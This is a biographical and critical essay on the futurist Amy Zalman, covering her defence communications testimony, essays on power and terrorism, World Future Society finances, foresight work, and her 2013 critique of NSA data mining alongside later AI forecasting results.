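# Amy Zalman: career and public views, from strategic communications to foresight and AI

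## Education, defence communications and the National War College, to 2014

Amy Zalman is an American futurist who works on defence and government strategy at the consulting firm Deloitte. Before that she advised the US military and private companies on communications, taught at the National War College in Washington and ran the World Future Society, a membership organisation for people who study the future. She advises defence agencies on the information environment they work in, and has written about machine intelligence since 2013.

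Zalman's career runs from strategic communications to strategic foresight. Strategic communications is the planned use of words, images and actions by a government or organisation to influence how chosen audiences think and act. A strategic narrative is a story about who a group is, what is happening and where it is heading, used to guide or influence action. Strategic foresight is the structured study of several possible futures to make better decisions now. People often confuse it with forecasting, which means estimating how likely a stated event is, so that the estimate can be scored later. A forecaster might put the chance of a coup in a country by next December at 10 per cent, and we could judge the forecaster's accuracy over many such estimates. A foresight team would describe three or four ways the country could look in fifteen years and ask which of today's plans would fail in each.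 Nobody can score that exercise in the same way, so foresight practitioners have no comparable track record.

### Training

Most public information about Zalman's career comes from biographical notes issued by employers and event hosts. Such notes are usually reliable on dates and job titles but much less reliable on achievements. According to SOIF's *Amy Zalman*, a note from the School of International Futures, she has a bachelor's degree from Columbia, a Master of Fine Arts from Cornell and a doctorate in Middle Eastern studies from New York University, and is proficient in Arabic and Hebrew. The Cornell degree was in poetry, according to Next G Alliance's *Amy Zalman*, a later note from an industry group for 6G mobile networks. She also held a Fulbright fellowship in Jordan and taught at Cornell, New York University and the New School.

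The title of her dissertation is not in these notes. She told Congress in 2007 that she was drawing on earlier research into narrative, the Middle East and the history of cultural relations between East and West, which is probably the best guide to what she studied. Some of her early criticism covered related subjects. SourceWatch's *Amy Zalman*, a wiki page, includes a February 2004 piece for *The Women's Review of Books* about Afghan women who claimed their human rights from within Islam rather than against it. The idea that people most readily adopt values expressed in terms they already accept became the core of her advice to the Pentagon a few years later.

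### Selling communications advice after 2001

*Strategic Communications and the Battle of Ideas* (2009), the transcript of a House Armed Services Committee hearing at which Zalman testified in July 2007, shows how badly US agencies thought they were doing. Adam Smith, who chaired the subcommittee, thought the United States was largely losing a public relations war to Osama bin Laden. He also wanted to know who was in charge, since the CIA, the Defense Department, the State Department and the White House each did some of the work. Linton Wells of the National Defense University called the government's performance since the attacks of September 2001 "very poor" and said the agencies had not even agreed on what strategic communication was. He had heard that the budget for public opinion research was $2.9 million, small even by the standards of an American election campaign. The Heritage Foundation,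 a conservative think tank, counted more than 30 reports published since the attacks about the country's failure to win hearts and minds abroad.

Zalman had been in this market since at least 2003, when she founded Oryx Communications with Larisa Breton. Breton had worked in advertising and publishing for 15 years, according to the company biography on SourceWatch's *Larisa Breton*, while Zalman contributed language skills and knowledge of the region. Oryx supported organisations that were expanding into the Middle East and North Africa, according to *Amy Zalman Biography*, a profile by the booking agency All American Speakers. Zalman also consulted for the Rendon Group, a Washington communications firm, as an Arabic media strategist on projects for US Central Command, Strategic Command and the Air Intelligence Agency, according to her Oryx biography, which SourceWatch reproduces.

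Zalman told the subcommittee about a private-sector effort she had worked on a couple of years earlier to produce materials for the Middle East. The people who made the materials were skilled and well-meaning, and the results were polished, but they never properly connected with the people who knew the region. She thought this problem could be solved if somebody planned for it before production began. Franklin Kramer, a former assistant secretary of defense who testified beside her, agreed and thought such projects needed specialists in marketing, in the culture, and in the medium, whether television, radio or the internet.

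From 2007 to 2012 Zalman worked at Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a large science and technology contractor that later became Leidos. According to SOIF, she developed market strategies and basic research projects there for government strategic communications, which meant helping the company work out what agencies needed and what it could offer them. She also founded Strategic Narrative, which offered to help governments and companies use storytelling to guide strategy and communications. Carnegie Council's *Amy Zalman*, a short note from an ethics institute in New York, calls it the Strategic Narrative Institute, "a global security foresight firm". None of these descriptions comes with a public account of results for particular clients, so readers can examine only her published arguments.

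### Stories already in progress

At the 2007 hearing, Zalman complained that officials had concentrated on amplifying the American story and had thought too little about what it was, or why anyone abroad would want to hear it. She told the subcommittee that a story is a structured way of recounting events and making sense of them. Both individuals and communities have stories, and members of a community learn from its story who belongs, what to admire and how to behave. Such a story has a proposed future instead of a real ending. Strategic communications works between the present and that future, by steering a story already under way towards a different continuation. This is the closest her early work comes to explaining why a communications specialist became a futurist.

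It follows that people may ignore American messages because they already have a story and do not need another, rather than out of hostility. It also follows that a message becomes credible when listeners recognise in it someone like themselves doing what they would think right. Zalman expressly distinguished this kind of credibility from factual accuracy. The distinction is realistic about audiences, but a little uncomfortable as advice to a government.

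In *Strategic Communications and the Battle of Ideas* (2007), her written statement for the same hearing, she asked the Pentagon to give up four assumptions:

- The United States faces one monolithic enemy ideology, as it did in the Cold War. Zalman wanted it to oppose violent extremism in any religious idiom, because talk of two sides encouraged Muslims to believe that America was at war with Islam.
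- A government can control the communications environment. Satellite television, mobile phones and the internet had ended that, she argued, and left only influence, through open participation.
- Culture is data, and whoever stockpiles the most has the advantage. She preferred to treat culture as a story that its members keep revising.
- The main task is to know the enemy. Sun Tzu's maxim, she pointed out, also tells commanders to know themselves, and American forces had little training in how they looked to others.

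Her evidence for the third point is weak. She quoted the Defense Department's dictionary, which defined culture as a man-made feature of the terrain, such as a road or a canal, and took this as a sign of how the military thought about foreign societies. But the entry also covers the names and legends on a map, and it defines the map-maker's sense of the word, not the anthropologist's. Her argument is stronger on what she called counter-narratives, messages that governments build to oppose an enemy's story directly. She compared culture to a river and the counter-narrative to a dam, which only builds up pressure behind it, and said communicators should work with the current. The argument relies mostly on this image, since the statement contains no case in which a counter-narrative made matters worse.

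When Smith asked for an example of the alternative, Zalman went back to the protests that had followed a *Newsweek* report about American guards at Guantánamo Bay throwing a Koran into a toilet. Washington replied that the United States respects Islam. Zalman had found several quite different conversations in Afghanistan, where the protests began. A local sheikh blamed foreign provocation and thought that Afghans did not protest in this way. President Hamid Karzai treated the demonstrations as a sign of young democracy. Many ordinary people were reacting to a series of events that included the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, and their grievance was about human rights more than religion. She suggested that if the State Department had followed these conversations, it could have joined them with more exact replies. The example illustrates listening well but is thin evidence that listening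 works, because nobody sent those replies.

The following year she applied the same thinking to military training. A Marine might deploy to three different cultures in as many years, so the services could not turn every member into a regional expert. In *Department of Defense Language and Cultural Awareness Transformation* (2008), her statement to another House subcommittee, Zalman proposed that all personnel learn cultural awareness as a portable skill before learning facts about a particular country. They would learn to notice their own habits and the other person's, and to adjust. She wanted Congress to commission an audit of existing courses and to see that cultural training had an institutional home. She mainly criticized what she called the "two worlds" mindset, in which Americans are modern and rational while people in the Middle East are traditional and perhaps less rational. She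 argued that this mindset had wasted analysts' time by making them puzzle over how bin Laden could use both ancient symbols and modern media, though there was nothing paradoxical about doing so.

Zalman wrote her most pointed attack on US policy with Jonathan Clarke, a former British diplomat (Carnegie Council, *Jonathan Clarke*). They published a short version, *Get out of the GWOT* (2009), in The Providence Journal and a longer one, *The Global War on Terror* (2009), in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*. They treated the "global war on terror" as a narrative with archetypes of good and evil, a beginning in September 2001 and an American victory at some unspecified date. They called the phrase a "floating signifier", a term from semiotics for a sign that speakers can attach to almost anything. The Bush administration could therefore present al-Qaeda and Saddam Hussein as parts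 of the same story, and other governments could relabel their own local conflicts. Clarke and Zalman warned the Obama administration against doing the same with the Taliban and al-Qaeda in Afghanistan. They also argued that the narrative "led directly" to the invasions of Afghanistan and Iraq, which is plausible for Iraq but overstated for Afghanistan, because al-Qaeda's leaders were there in 2001.

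### The 2012 essay on power

By July 2012 Zalman had turned her criticism to the terms "soft power" and "hard power", in *How Power Really Works in the 21st Century* (2012), an essay for the online magazine The Globalist. Joseph Nye, the Harvard political scientist, introduced "soft power" in the early 1990s. Soft power is getting others to want what you want through attraction; hard power uses force or payment. Zalman credited Nye with naming the symbolic side of power when most analysts thought about armies and money, but she objected to how the two labels had since affected people's thinking.

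She began by arguing that every era has mixed coercion and attraction, in proportions that depend on its technology. When power rested on raw materials, it belonged to whoever physically controlled them. Now much of it rests on information, global commerce and media, and ordinary people can communicate globally. Getting results abroad therefore depends heavily on how people interpret events, which they do through stories about who they are and where they are going.

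From there she argued that force itself has become partly symbolic, since anyone can record a violent act and send the recording round the world. Her main example was the photographs of American guards humiliating Iraqi prisoners at Abu Ghraib. Once violence becomes an image, in her view, it turns into "a different weapon with a different mechanism". Development aid, which officials class as soft power, can also be coercive. Military forces, supposedly the hard instrument, can use joint exercises or peacekeeping to create conditions in which development projects succeed.

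Zalman thought the labels "hard" and "soft" did harm because they hid what each tool of power could do. An analyst who classes defence as "hard" overlooks how far its success depends on how people interpret it, and one who classes culture and diplomacy as "soft" overlooks how a state can coerce with them. She thought the same habit led many in the US security community to believe that states own hard power while groups such as al-Qaeda specialise in soft power, although Mexican drug cartels were using violence to limit what states could do and states were learning marketing. She thought "smart power", Hillary Clinton's phrase for using every tool together, did not go far enough, because each tool contains both hard and soft elements. She advised calling all of it power, and asking what an action can achieve and under what circumstances before deciding what to call it.

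Nye already accepted much of this. In February 2011, seventeen months before Zalman's essay, Nye presented a new book, *The Future of Power*, to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Nye defined power there as the ability to affect others to get what you want, by coercion, by payment, or by attraction and persuasion. These categories describe how an action works on someone, so they do not tie armies to one kind of power and aid budgets to another. In Nye's example from the Egyptian uprising that winter, Washington could threaten to cut military aid so that the Egyptian army would not shoot protesters, and at the same time craft a narrative to attract the younger generation. The threat is a more concrete case of using aid to coerce than any in Zalman's essay. Nye also held that in an information age it matters whose story wins as well as whose army does.

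The essay's criticism largely fails against Nye's definitions but works better against the way people in Washington use the words. Nye slipped into that usage too, speaking of "soft-power instruments" and "hard-power instruments" as though the choice of tool determined whether power was hard or soft. He also supplied some evidence for the storage boxes. Clinton and the defense secretary, Robert Gates, had agreed to transfer an aid programme from the Defense Department to the State Department. Congress then cut the programme's budget in half, although nothing in it had changed.

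Zalman's main addition is the idea that a single act can work as both hard and soft power, sometimes against the interests of whoever commits it. Nye mostly described the two as things a government combines, but also noticed that growing military strength frightens neighbours into forming coalitions. Abu Ghraib was not a combination of this kind, because the guards used force on prisoners in a closed building and the photographs then repelled a worldwide audience that the guards had never thought about.

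Her remedy is less convincing than her diagnosis. Suppose a government gives in after a foreign power holds a naval exercise off its coast. To judge what the exercise achieved, an analyst has to know whether the government was afraid, hoped for a reward or had changed its mind, because compliance out of fear tends to end when the ships leave. Those are Nye's three means, and Zalman put nothing in their place, so an analyst who took her advice would soon need to reinvent them.

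### The National War College and the Boston essays

In 2012 Zalman left SAIC for the National War College, which prepares senior officers and officials for high-level posts. Until 2014 she was a professor there and its first Department of Defense Chair of Information Integration. According to All American Speakers, her mandate was to advance the teaching of "the information element of national power". The phrase comes from US military education, where instructors teach information as one of four means by which a state gains its ends, alongside diplomatic, military and economic ones. In her 2012 essay, Zalman had just argued that information is part of the other three. The biographies do not record how far she changed the curriculum.

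SOIF also lists her as a member of the steering committee of the National Defense University's Foresight Initiative and as a speaker on NATO courses in Turkey, Azerbaijan and Latvia and at the special operations command's university, but gives no dates. She also continued to write for the public. Her author page at The Globalist, *Amy Zalman*, includes a June 2013 essay on the National Security Agency's data mining.

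The best example of her thinking from these years is a two-part essay on the Boston Marathon bombing of April 2013. She published it little more than a week after the attack, with a disclaimer that the views were hers and not the college's. Politicians were already demanding that the government treat the bombers as enemy combatants and put Muslim communities under sweeping surveillance. In the first part, The Globalist's *Post-Boston* (2013), Zalman answered that the armed campaign against terrorism had not worked and that the country needed to return to a war of ideas, but a different one. The earlier attempt had copied the Cold War, in which two states embodied two ideologies. Al-Qaeda lacked that coherence and offered a loose story of glory through sacrifice, which local groups could adapt to their own grievances. Killing a member could even strengthen the story by giving others a martyr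 to avenge.

In the second part of *Post-Boston* (2013), she described a new kind of attacker she thought was emerging, under three headings. A "hybrid" terrorist feels some tie to a group but acts without its direction. A "multi-motivational" one mixes vague ideology with personal triggers such as losing work or feeling shut out. In "narrative" terrorism, someone assembles a private account of the world from online material, without a training camp or a leader to impose one. Such a person may have travelled widely and met many ideas, yet believe an account that excludes most of them.

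Zalman therefore recommends that governments address several motives at once, since removing one leaves the rest in place. She says schools should teach students to think flexibly and withhold judgement. Counterterrorism messages should start from what a would-be extremist already believes, because flat contradiction does not persuade people. She also wants politicians to keep immigration reform out of the debate about extremism, since nobody turns to violence because of being from another country.

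The advice on schools rests on Zalman's claim that there is "strong evidence" of a fairly consistent psychological profile among violent extremists, mainly rigid thinking and feelings of alienation, but she cited no evidence. Even if the claim is true, it would do little to identify attackers, because a great many people are rigid or alienated and almost none of them commit attacks. Zalman partly conceded this when she observed that most people in similar circumstances do not choose terrorism.

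In her 2007 testimony, Zalman told Congress that the United States should take part in global communications openly. This makes it difficult for the government to use messages from inside an extremist's worldview, because someone who already believes that America is at war with Islam is unlikely to accept a new reading of that belief from the American government, however well it fits. The government could hide its role, which would break her rule, or work through people the audience trusts, whom it cannot fully direct. The Boston essay contains no answer to this problem and no example of a programme that had solved it.

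## The World Future Society, Prescient, Georgetown and Deloitte, from 2014

Zalman left the National War College in 2014 to become chief executive and president of the World Future Society, which Edward Cornish had founded in 1966 for anyone curious about the future. She was its third leader, according to SOIF. Her predecessor, Timothy Mack, had run it since 2004, according to *Tim Mack, Founder*, a page from AAI Foresight, the consultancy he set up next.

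The society was best known for *The Futurist*, a magazine it had published every two months since 1967. The magazine took no position on what the future would or should be like and aimed to be a "neutral clearinghouse of ideas", according to the University of Michigan Library. The library lists Isaac Asimov, Buckminster Fuller, Al Gore and Václav Havel among the magazine's contributors. Members received the magazine in return for their dues and could pay separately to attend an annual conference.

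Zalman's job was to keep the clearinghouse but change the society's business model. SOIF describes her mandate as turning the society into a global network of people, resources and activities, and her speaker biography at All American Speakers calls this a move away from "a publishing business model". The society had good reason to change, because its revenue had fallen every year since at least 2011 and its liabilities far exceeded its assets.

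### "Now futurism"

The magazine *Engineering & Technology* interviewed Zalman in November 2014, soon after she started. In *Interview* (2014), she doubted that any futurist today could be satisfied to "merely present a scenario" of tomorrow's world. Futurists study the future, she said, "but our actions are in the present". She called this approach "now futurism" and saw an immense need for it.

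The idea follows from what she told Congress in 2007 about steering a story already under way. It was less new to foresight than the name suggests. In the 1970s, planners at the oil company Shell were already writing scenarios to change managers' decisions, and most definitions of strategic foresight mention present decisions. But the idea suited an organisation that wanted members to take part in something rather than read about it.

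Now futurism also makes futurists harder to judge. Readers can check a description of the world in 2030 when that year arrives. But if the futurist has helped a client act on it, the client may have prevented what it described, and a good warning becomes hard to tell from a false alarm.

### What happened to *The Futurist*

The World Future Society stopped publishing its magazine, *The Futurist*, after the December 2014 issue. In July 2015 it announced that the magazine would return in 2016 under an interim publisher, Mark Drapeau, according to Technical.ly's *World Future Society is bringing back its flagship magazine, ‘The Futurist’* (2015). Drapeau added in a note to the site that one new issue would appear that week at the annual conference in San Francisco and another towards the end of the year, before a full relaunch in early 2016. The relaunch seems never to have happened. Mondo Times,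 a media directory, lists Summer 2015 as the last issue.

The society also sold its academic journal, *World Future Review*, to SAGE Publications in 2015. In the *AAI Foresight Year-End Report*, Mack (2015) welcomed the relaunch under SAGE and said he had joined the new editorial board.

By the summer of 2016 the society planned to replace *The Futurist* with a digital collection of articles from around the web and pieces by members, according to *WorldFuture 2016 Preview, Part 1* (Rosenstein, 2016). A private online network for members had become the main benefit of joining. At that July's conference, members pressed the board for details of what they were now paying for, and many worried that they had no publication to show prospective members, according to a report by AAI Foresight, Mack's firm. Deborah Peacock, a board member, told them that the board had suspended the magazine for financial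 reasons and that the new society was still taking shape. Soon afterwards the society began raising money for members' ideas, including a revival of *The Futurist*.

### Did she raise profits?

All American Speakers also credits Zalman with reorganising the society, renewing its board, reviving its brand and raising net profit "significantly". The claim about profit is unusual among the claims in her biographies because outsiders can check it. The society filed annual tax returns, and ProPublica's *World Future Society* gives these totals, in thousands of dollars:

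| Year to August | Revenue | Expenses | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1,323 | 1,242 | 80 |
| 2012 | 1,225 | 943 | 283 |
| 2013 | 1,146 | 1,024 | 122 |
| 2014 | 971 | 979 | −8 |
| 2015 | 927 | 681 | 246 |
| 2016 | 739 | 685 | 54 |

Mack led the society for most or all of the year to August 2014, and the following year was Zalman's first full one. A small loss became a surplus of $246,137 that year, so the claim is literally true. But Mack had a larger surplus in 2012, and Zalman's came entirely from a 30 per cent cut in expenses, since revenue fell again. Staff costs accounted for nearly nine-tenths of the cut, according to the fuller copy of the return on Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofit filings.

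The surplus did not bring in any cash either. The society's bank balance fell from $54,445 to $32,342 over the year. The surplus and the change in cash differ mostly because of deferred revenue, which is money received for something not yet delivered, such as the remaining months of a membership. Under the accounting method the society then used, that money counted as income only on delivery. Deferred revenue fell by $226,229 during the year, so the society booked that much more income than it collected. Without this, the surplus would have been about $20,000. Mack's good year in 2012 may have been similar, because the society's total liabilities fell by about $249,000 that year.

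The next return is harder to interpret because the society had switched to recording income when the money arrived. Reported membership income fell from $412,032 to $175,317, but most of that drop is probably an effect of the switch. If nearly all the deferred revenue was dues and subscriptions, members had paid only about $186,000 in cash the year before. That assumption is reasonable because the conference took place in July and the society had little else to sell in advance. On this estimate, the dues received had fallen well below the published figure before Zalman left, and then fell a little further.

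The balance sheet improved for a similar reason. The society's net assets rose from minus $384,904 to $88,000, but $418,435 of that increase came from the change of accounting method, according to Siviq. The new method leaves prepaid memberships out of the accounts, although the society still had to serve those members. The 2016 return also shows $90,000 from "disqualified persons", the tax-law term for a charity's insiders and largest donors. Without that money the society would have lost about $35,500.

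Zalman therefore cut costs quickly in an organisation that needed it, which is an achievement, but a smaller one than the biography implies. The board did change. Eric Meade became chairman in September 2014, chosen by either the members or the board (UVA Magazine, *Eric Meade*, 2014), and four of the ten officers and directors on the 2015 return had not been on the previous one. There is no comparable evidence for the claim about the brand.

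### Departure in 2016

Zalman left in 2016. Julie Friedman Steele, a 3D-printing executive who chaired the board, succeeded her as interim chief executive. The handover may have happened by March, because a University of Hawaii futures centre lists an interview that month with "Julie Steele, President" in a report published by the Hawaii State Legislature. But the centre wrote the report later that year and may have used the title she held by then. The society moved its headquarters to Chicago. Neither the tax return nor the accounts by Rosenstein and AAI Foresight give a reason for Zalman's departure.

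About 530 people came to the 2016 conference, when the society had "almost 3,000" members. Its revenue then fell from $299,579 in 2017 to $32,979 in 2018 and $543 in 2019. It would be unfair to blame Zalman for this outcome, because the decline had begun under Mack and Steele's board ran the society in those years. But the magazine disappeared while Zalman was in charge, before the network meant to replace it was ready, and members complained about this in 2016.

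### Prescient and the Foresight Sandbox

In 2017 Zalman founded Prescient, a foresight consultancy in Washington. Its clients were large companies, government and military organisations, and nonprofits, according to World Trade Symposium's speaker's note *Dr. Amy Zalman*, which names none of them. The podcaster Francis Hellyer, who interviewed her, lists strategic retreats and executive education among Prescient's services.

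She also founded and directed the Foresight Sandbox, which trained business and government leaders in strategic foresight. It was a joint venture with Arizona State University's School for the Future of Innovation in Society. Public speaking was also part of the business, and All American Speakers estimates her fee at $10,000 to $20,000 an event.

Prescient advertised that its clients "manage the future by creating it", a line that Future-Proof's *139. The anticipation advantage, with Amy Zalman* repeats in its introduction. The slogan promises too much. A company can choose its products and a government its policies, but neither creates most of the conditions that determine whether those choices succeed. Foresight is useful largely because clients can't control so much of the future.

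The Future-Proof interview was about whether anticipation is a skill, a mindset or both, and how it differs from critical and strategic thinking. Describing her own work in April 2020, Zalman wrote that a futurist usually spends many hours helping other people get better at recognising uncertainty, which suggests that she sees anticipation largely as a skill. Learners practise noticing which parts of a plan depend on things that could change. A university, for instance, may have budgeted for years on the unwritten assumption that the number of eighteen-year-olds would stay steady.

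Zalman placed foresight close to strategy in a 2020 interview for the US Army, The Convergence's *20. Strategic Foresight and Shifting Paradigms with Dr. Amy Zalman*. The episode's notes describe strategic foresight as a way of thinking that helps people develop a strategy "appropriate for the moment". On that view, planners have to consider which conditions a strategy might meet before they choose one. Critical thinking is different from both foresight and strategy. A critic can find every error in a university's budget without questioning the number of students, because nobody has made a claim about that number that the critic could test.

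The same interview covered the distinction between the nature and character of war. Officers learn that war's nature, organised violence for political ends, stays the same while its character changes with weapons and methods. Applying this distinction is a good exercise in anticipation for a military audience, because they have to say what they expect to stay the same. Zalman had written for that audience the year before in *Maximizing the Power of Strategic Foresight* (2019), published in *Joint Force Quarterly*, a US military journal.

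### Teaching at Georgetown

Zalman taught strategic foresight in Georgetown University's Communication, Culture and Technology programme from 2016 to 2021, according to Next G Alliance. Georgetown listed her as adjunct faculty, meaning she taught part-time alongside her consulting, though some of her biographies call her simply a professor there. Her course in autumn 2018 was Foresight Methods and Practice.

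Georgetown University announced the course in a news item about a talk she had given, *CCT Adjunct Faculty Amy Zalman at the Wiley Society Executive Seminar*. The talk, "Using the Power of Uncertainty to Shape the Future", best shows her method at work. She gave it at the Newseum in Washington that June, apparently in 2018, to people who worked in research communications, the business of publishing and circulating scientific findings.

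Zalman began with changes that were not specific to journals, suggesting that political power, communications technology and the human body would all change over the next 30 years. She then asked how each change could affect her audience.

Zalman asked whether research funding would also shift if power kept moving from national governments into private hands, and whether that would change how results reach readers. To pursue the question, a learned society could work out how much of its income depends on journals that university libraries buy, and what would happen if private funders insisted on free access to the work they pay for. In 2018 the Gates Foundation was already doing so, having required immediate open access since 2017.

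She described two opposite outcomes of communications technology. Media that let everyone interact all the time might bring universities, amateur scientists and journals together, or might let researchers bypass the journals altogether. A publisher cannot plan for only one of these, so the exercise is useful for finding something worth doing in both cases, such as building services that researchers would pay for even if they could publish elsewhere.

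Her last topic was human enhancement. She wondered whether "normal" people would need affirmative action to get hired if other applicants had implants, genetic enhancements or drugs that sharpened their thinking. The question is thought-provoking, but it was her least useful one for a journal publisher, because no decision that a publisher faced in 2018 depended on the answer.

Zalman's talk gave her audience good questions, which is the method's appeal, but it didn't indicate how likely any of the changes were, which is its main weakness. A publisher with a limited budget needs at least a rough estimate of those odds, because preparing for the collapse of library subscriptions uses money it could spend on something else. Forecasting would help with this, and the two methods work better together than either does alone.

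### The pandemic

In *Imagination*, an essay published in The Globalist on 13 April 2020, Zalman wrote that until about a month earlier her job had been to help people notice uncertainty. With the arrival of Covid-19, uncertainty was everywhere, and her clients needed help coping with it. She thought that living with so much uncertainty terrified modern people, and she wanted imagination to play a larger part in planning for pandemics.

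She began by arguing that scientists can predict because they control, or try to control, all the variables, while outside the laboratory too many variables affect one another. But prediction doesn't require control. Astronomers predict eclipses, and forecasters predict the weather well several days ahead, without controlling either. Prediction depends on how well people understand a system and how quickly small errors grow. In April 2020 epidemiologists could say something useful about hospital admissions two weeks ahead but very little about the following winter. A hospital manager needed a forecast for those two weeks and several scenarios for the winter.

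A lack of imagination was also probably not the main problem. In 2019 the US health department ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion, in which a respiratory virus reached the United States from China and overwhelmed hospitals. Officials had imagined the event quite accurately but had not bought enough equipment or settled who was in charge. Zalman's own idea of now futurism explains this failure better, since too little action followed the scenario.

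That December she returned to the pandemic in *What COVID Reveals* (2020), a talk on global governance for NSI, a research firm whose audience included government staff. She said, among other things, that second- and third-order effects now arrive sooner. For example, a virus closes schools, so parents stay home from work and a factory misses its deliveries. She reviewed what existing epidemiological and geopolitical scenarios took into account and proposed sample measures for a world in which power is more widely distributed. The measures take the talk further than the April essay, because a team that has chosen its measures in advance can tell which of its scenarios is coming true.

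### Deloitte

Zalman is now a senior manager and futurist in Deloitte's Government and Public Services practice, with the title Advisory Specialist Leader for Defense, Security and Justice. According to Next G Alliance, she designs strategies and programmes that help defence and civilian agencies "thrive in the global information environment", now and in the future. She taught the same subject at the War College, and now brings to it the foresight methods she has used since. The Next G Alliance note does not mention particular projects or clients.

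Her other biographies differ on what she does now. The Globalist and World Trade Symposium still describe her as head of Prescient and a teacher at Georgetown. A biography from IRES, a Moroccan policy institute, filed in December 2022, lists her as running the Strategic Narrative Institute, her earlier consultancy. All American Speakers does too, and still lists Georgetown as current. Its page is marked as updated in January 2026, but agencies often update a page without rewriting the text. The Next G Alliance note is the better guide because it includes the Deloitte job, puts Prescient in the past tense and gives an end date for Georgetown.

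The note is undated and does not give her start date at Deloitte. NSI still listed her as chief executive of Prescient in December 2020, so she probably moved in 2021 or later.

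## Her arguments about machine intelligence, 2013 and 2025

Zalman first wrote about machine intelligence while she was at the National War College. In early June 2013, newspapers published documents from Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), showing that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. She responded about a week later with *Beware the NSA* (2013) in The Globalist. Much of the public argument was about privacy, but Zalman asked whether data mining (searching large data sets by computer for patterns or for records of a chosen kind) would make anyone safer.

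### The needle and the haystack

Former CIA director Leon Panetta's chief of staff had remarked that finding a needle in a haystack requires a haystack. Zalman replied that the searcher first needs a theory of what sets the needle apart from dry grass and whether it leaves digital traces at all. The searcher also needs enough known needles to be sure of recognising the next one. Without these, she argued, a search mostly produces false positives, in this case innocent people.

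This argument rested on a more general claim that anyone who selects data already assumes a story about the world outside the data. For example, an agency that collects search histories assumes that people who plan violence prepare for it online, and that their searches differ from other people's. It can test that assumption against known plotters, but not by collecting more search histories from everyone else.

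Her example of good data mining was the work of Orley Ashenfelter, a Princeton economist who had used rainfall and temperature to predict the quality of Bordeaux wines. Ashenfelter started with a theory of how weather makes good wine and collected only the data it required. Zalman thought that if he had added the French population, farm strikes and motorway traffic, he might have been overwhelmed by information. A more precise reason to leave them out is that he had only a few dozen vintages to learn from. If he had tested a hundred unrelated variables against them, about five would have seemed to matter by chance at the usual 5 per cent threshold. A formula that included those five would have predicted new wines badly, even though it fitted the old ones well.

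Ashenfelter also knew from auction prices how each old vintage had turned out. Counterterrorism analysts have far fewer past cases, and those cases differ more from one another than claret vintages do.

Zalman also warned, citing the statistician Nate Silver, that people overrate data that are easy to collect and dismiss data that are hard to get. An agency can gather online searches far more easily than it can learn how conspirators work in Peshawar, so it may believe that the searches matter more. She wanted leaders to press analysts on whether their story was the right one, and whether they were using a source for its insight or just because they had it. She asked for money, training and hiring to support this, but did not suggest amounts or describe an agency that had done it well.

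Her own work shows how hard it is to form a good theory of the needle. The profile of extremists in her Boston essays, written seven weeks earlier, fails the tests she set for the NSA, because rigid thinking and alienation leave no clear digital trace.

The remark about the haystack was also more reasonable than she allowed. The NSA mainly used the phone records to trace the contacts of numbers it already suspected. An investigator who has a suspect's number needs no theory of what terrorists look like, and can't know in advance whose records will matter. But in January 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation.

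### Why more data can mean more false alarms

Zalman did not quantify false positives, but a hypothetical example shows how serious the problem is. Suppose a country of 300 million people contains 3,000 plotters, and a test is right 99 per cent of the time for plotters and non-plotters alike. The test would correctly flag about 2,970 plotters and wrongly flag about 3 million other people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
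|---|---|---|---|
| Plotters | 2,970 | 30 | 3,000 |
| Everyone else | 2,999,970 | 296,997,030 | 299,997,000 |

The test flags nearly all the plotters, but it also flags about 3 million innocent people. Because plotters are so rare, only about one flag in a thousand is correct. For even half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall from one innocent person in a hundred to about one in a hundred thousand.

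More data can help if they are of a different kind. Suppose investigators gave everyone the test flagged a second, equally accurate test that was independent of the first. About 2,940 plotters and 30,000 innocent people would remain, and one flag in eleven would be correct. But independent tests are hard to find. A novelist who reads about explosives for a book will look suspicious in her search history, her library loans and her online purchases. So Zalman was right about collecting more of the same data, but her claim that collecting more would not solve the problem was too broad.

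### Learning without a theory

Her claim that a search needs a theory has held up less well. Many AI systems now learn patterns that no analyst specified. Developers give such a system many examples with the right answers attached, and the system adjusts millions of internal numbers until its answers come close to the right ones. In 2018 Google researchers trained a system on photographs of the retina from more than 280,000 patients, and found that it could tell men's eyes from women's with high accuracy, though eye doctors could not see the difference and had no theory of it.

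But the researchers had a great many examples, and they knew the sex of each patient. Zalman's demand for enough known needles therefore still holds for systems of this kind, and it is hard to meet for terrorism. A country with a few hundred known plotters gives a system little to learn from, and the rarity problem still applies when the agency uses that system on millions of people. An agency could instead look for anyone who behaves unusually, which requires no examples, but most unusual people are harmless.

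Large language models complicate this further, because they have learned from a vast amount of text about history, politics and crime. They can apply that background to a question with few past cases, which is roughly what Zalman wanted experienced analysts to do.

### Machine forecasters

In 2013 Zalman wrote that people, not data, are powerful, because people grasp the context of an event and can build algorithms that capture it. Forecasting is a good test of that claim, since it depends on context and can be scored. Until recently the scores supported her. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thought they were now close.

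The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal forecasting contest open to people and machines. In September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, according to *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, separately compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals won by only 0.26 points per question. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 94 per cent of the time, so the result doesn't show that the professionals were better. The professionals had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Four of the ten professionals beat every bot. A team of all 274 bots trailed by 12 points, so the near tie depends on picking good bots.

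Someone defending Zalman could answer that people built these forecasters. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander says they usually consist of a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude inside a "scaffold", a program that leads it through a long research process with prompts and tools. The scaffold contains human judgement about how to research a question, but it seems to matter less and less. In November, Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) put the general models only about six months behind the specialised ones. Data on their own still do nothing, as Zalman said, but a machine can now supply much of the understanding of context that she thought only people had.

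Success at forecasting does not show that machines can now find her needle. A forecasting question usually concerns a public event and is settled on a known date, so developers learn quickly whether a system is any good. An agency searching for plotters rarely finds out which of the people it ignored were dangerous.

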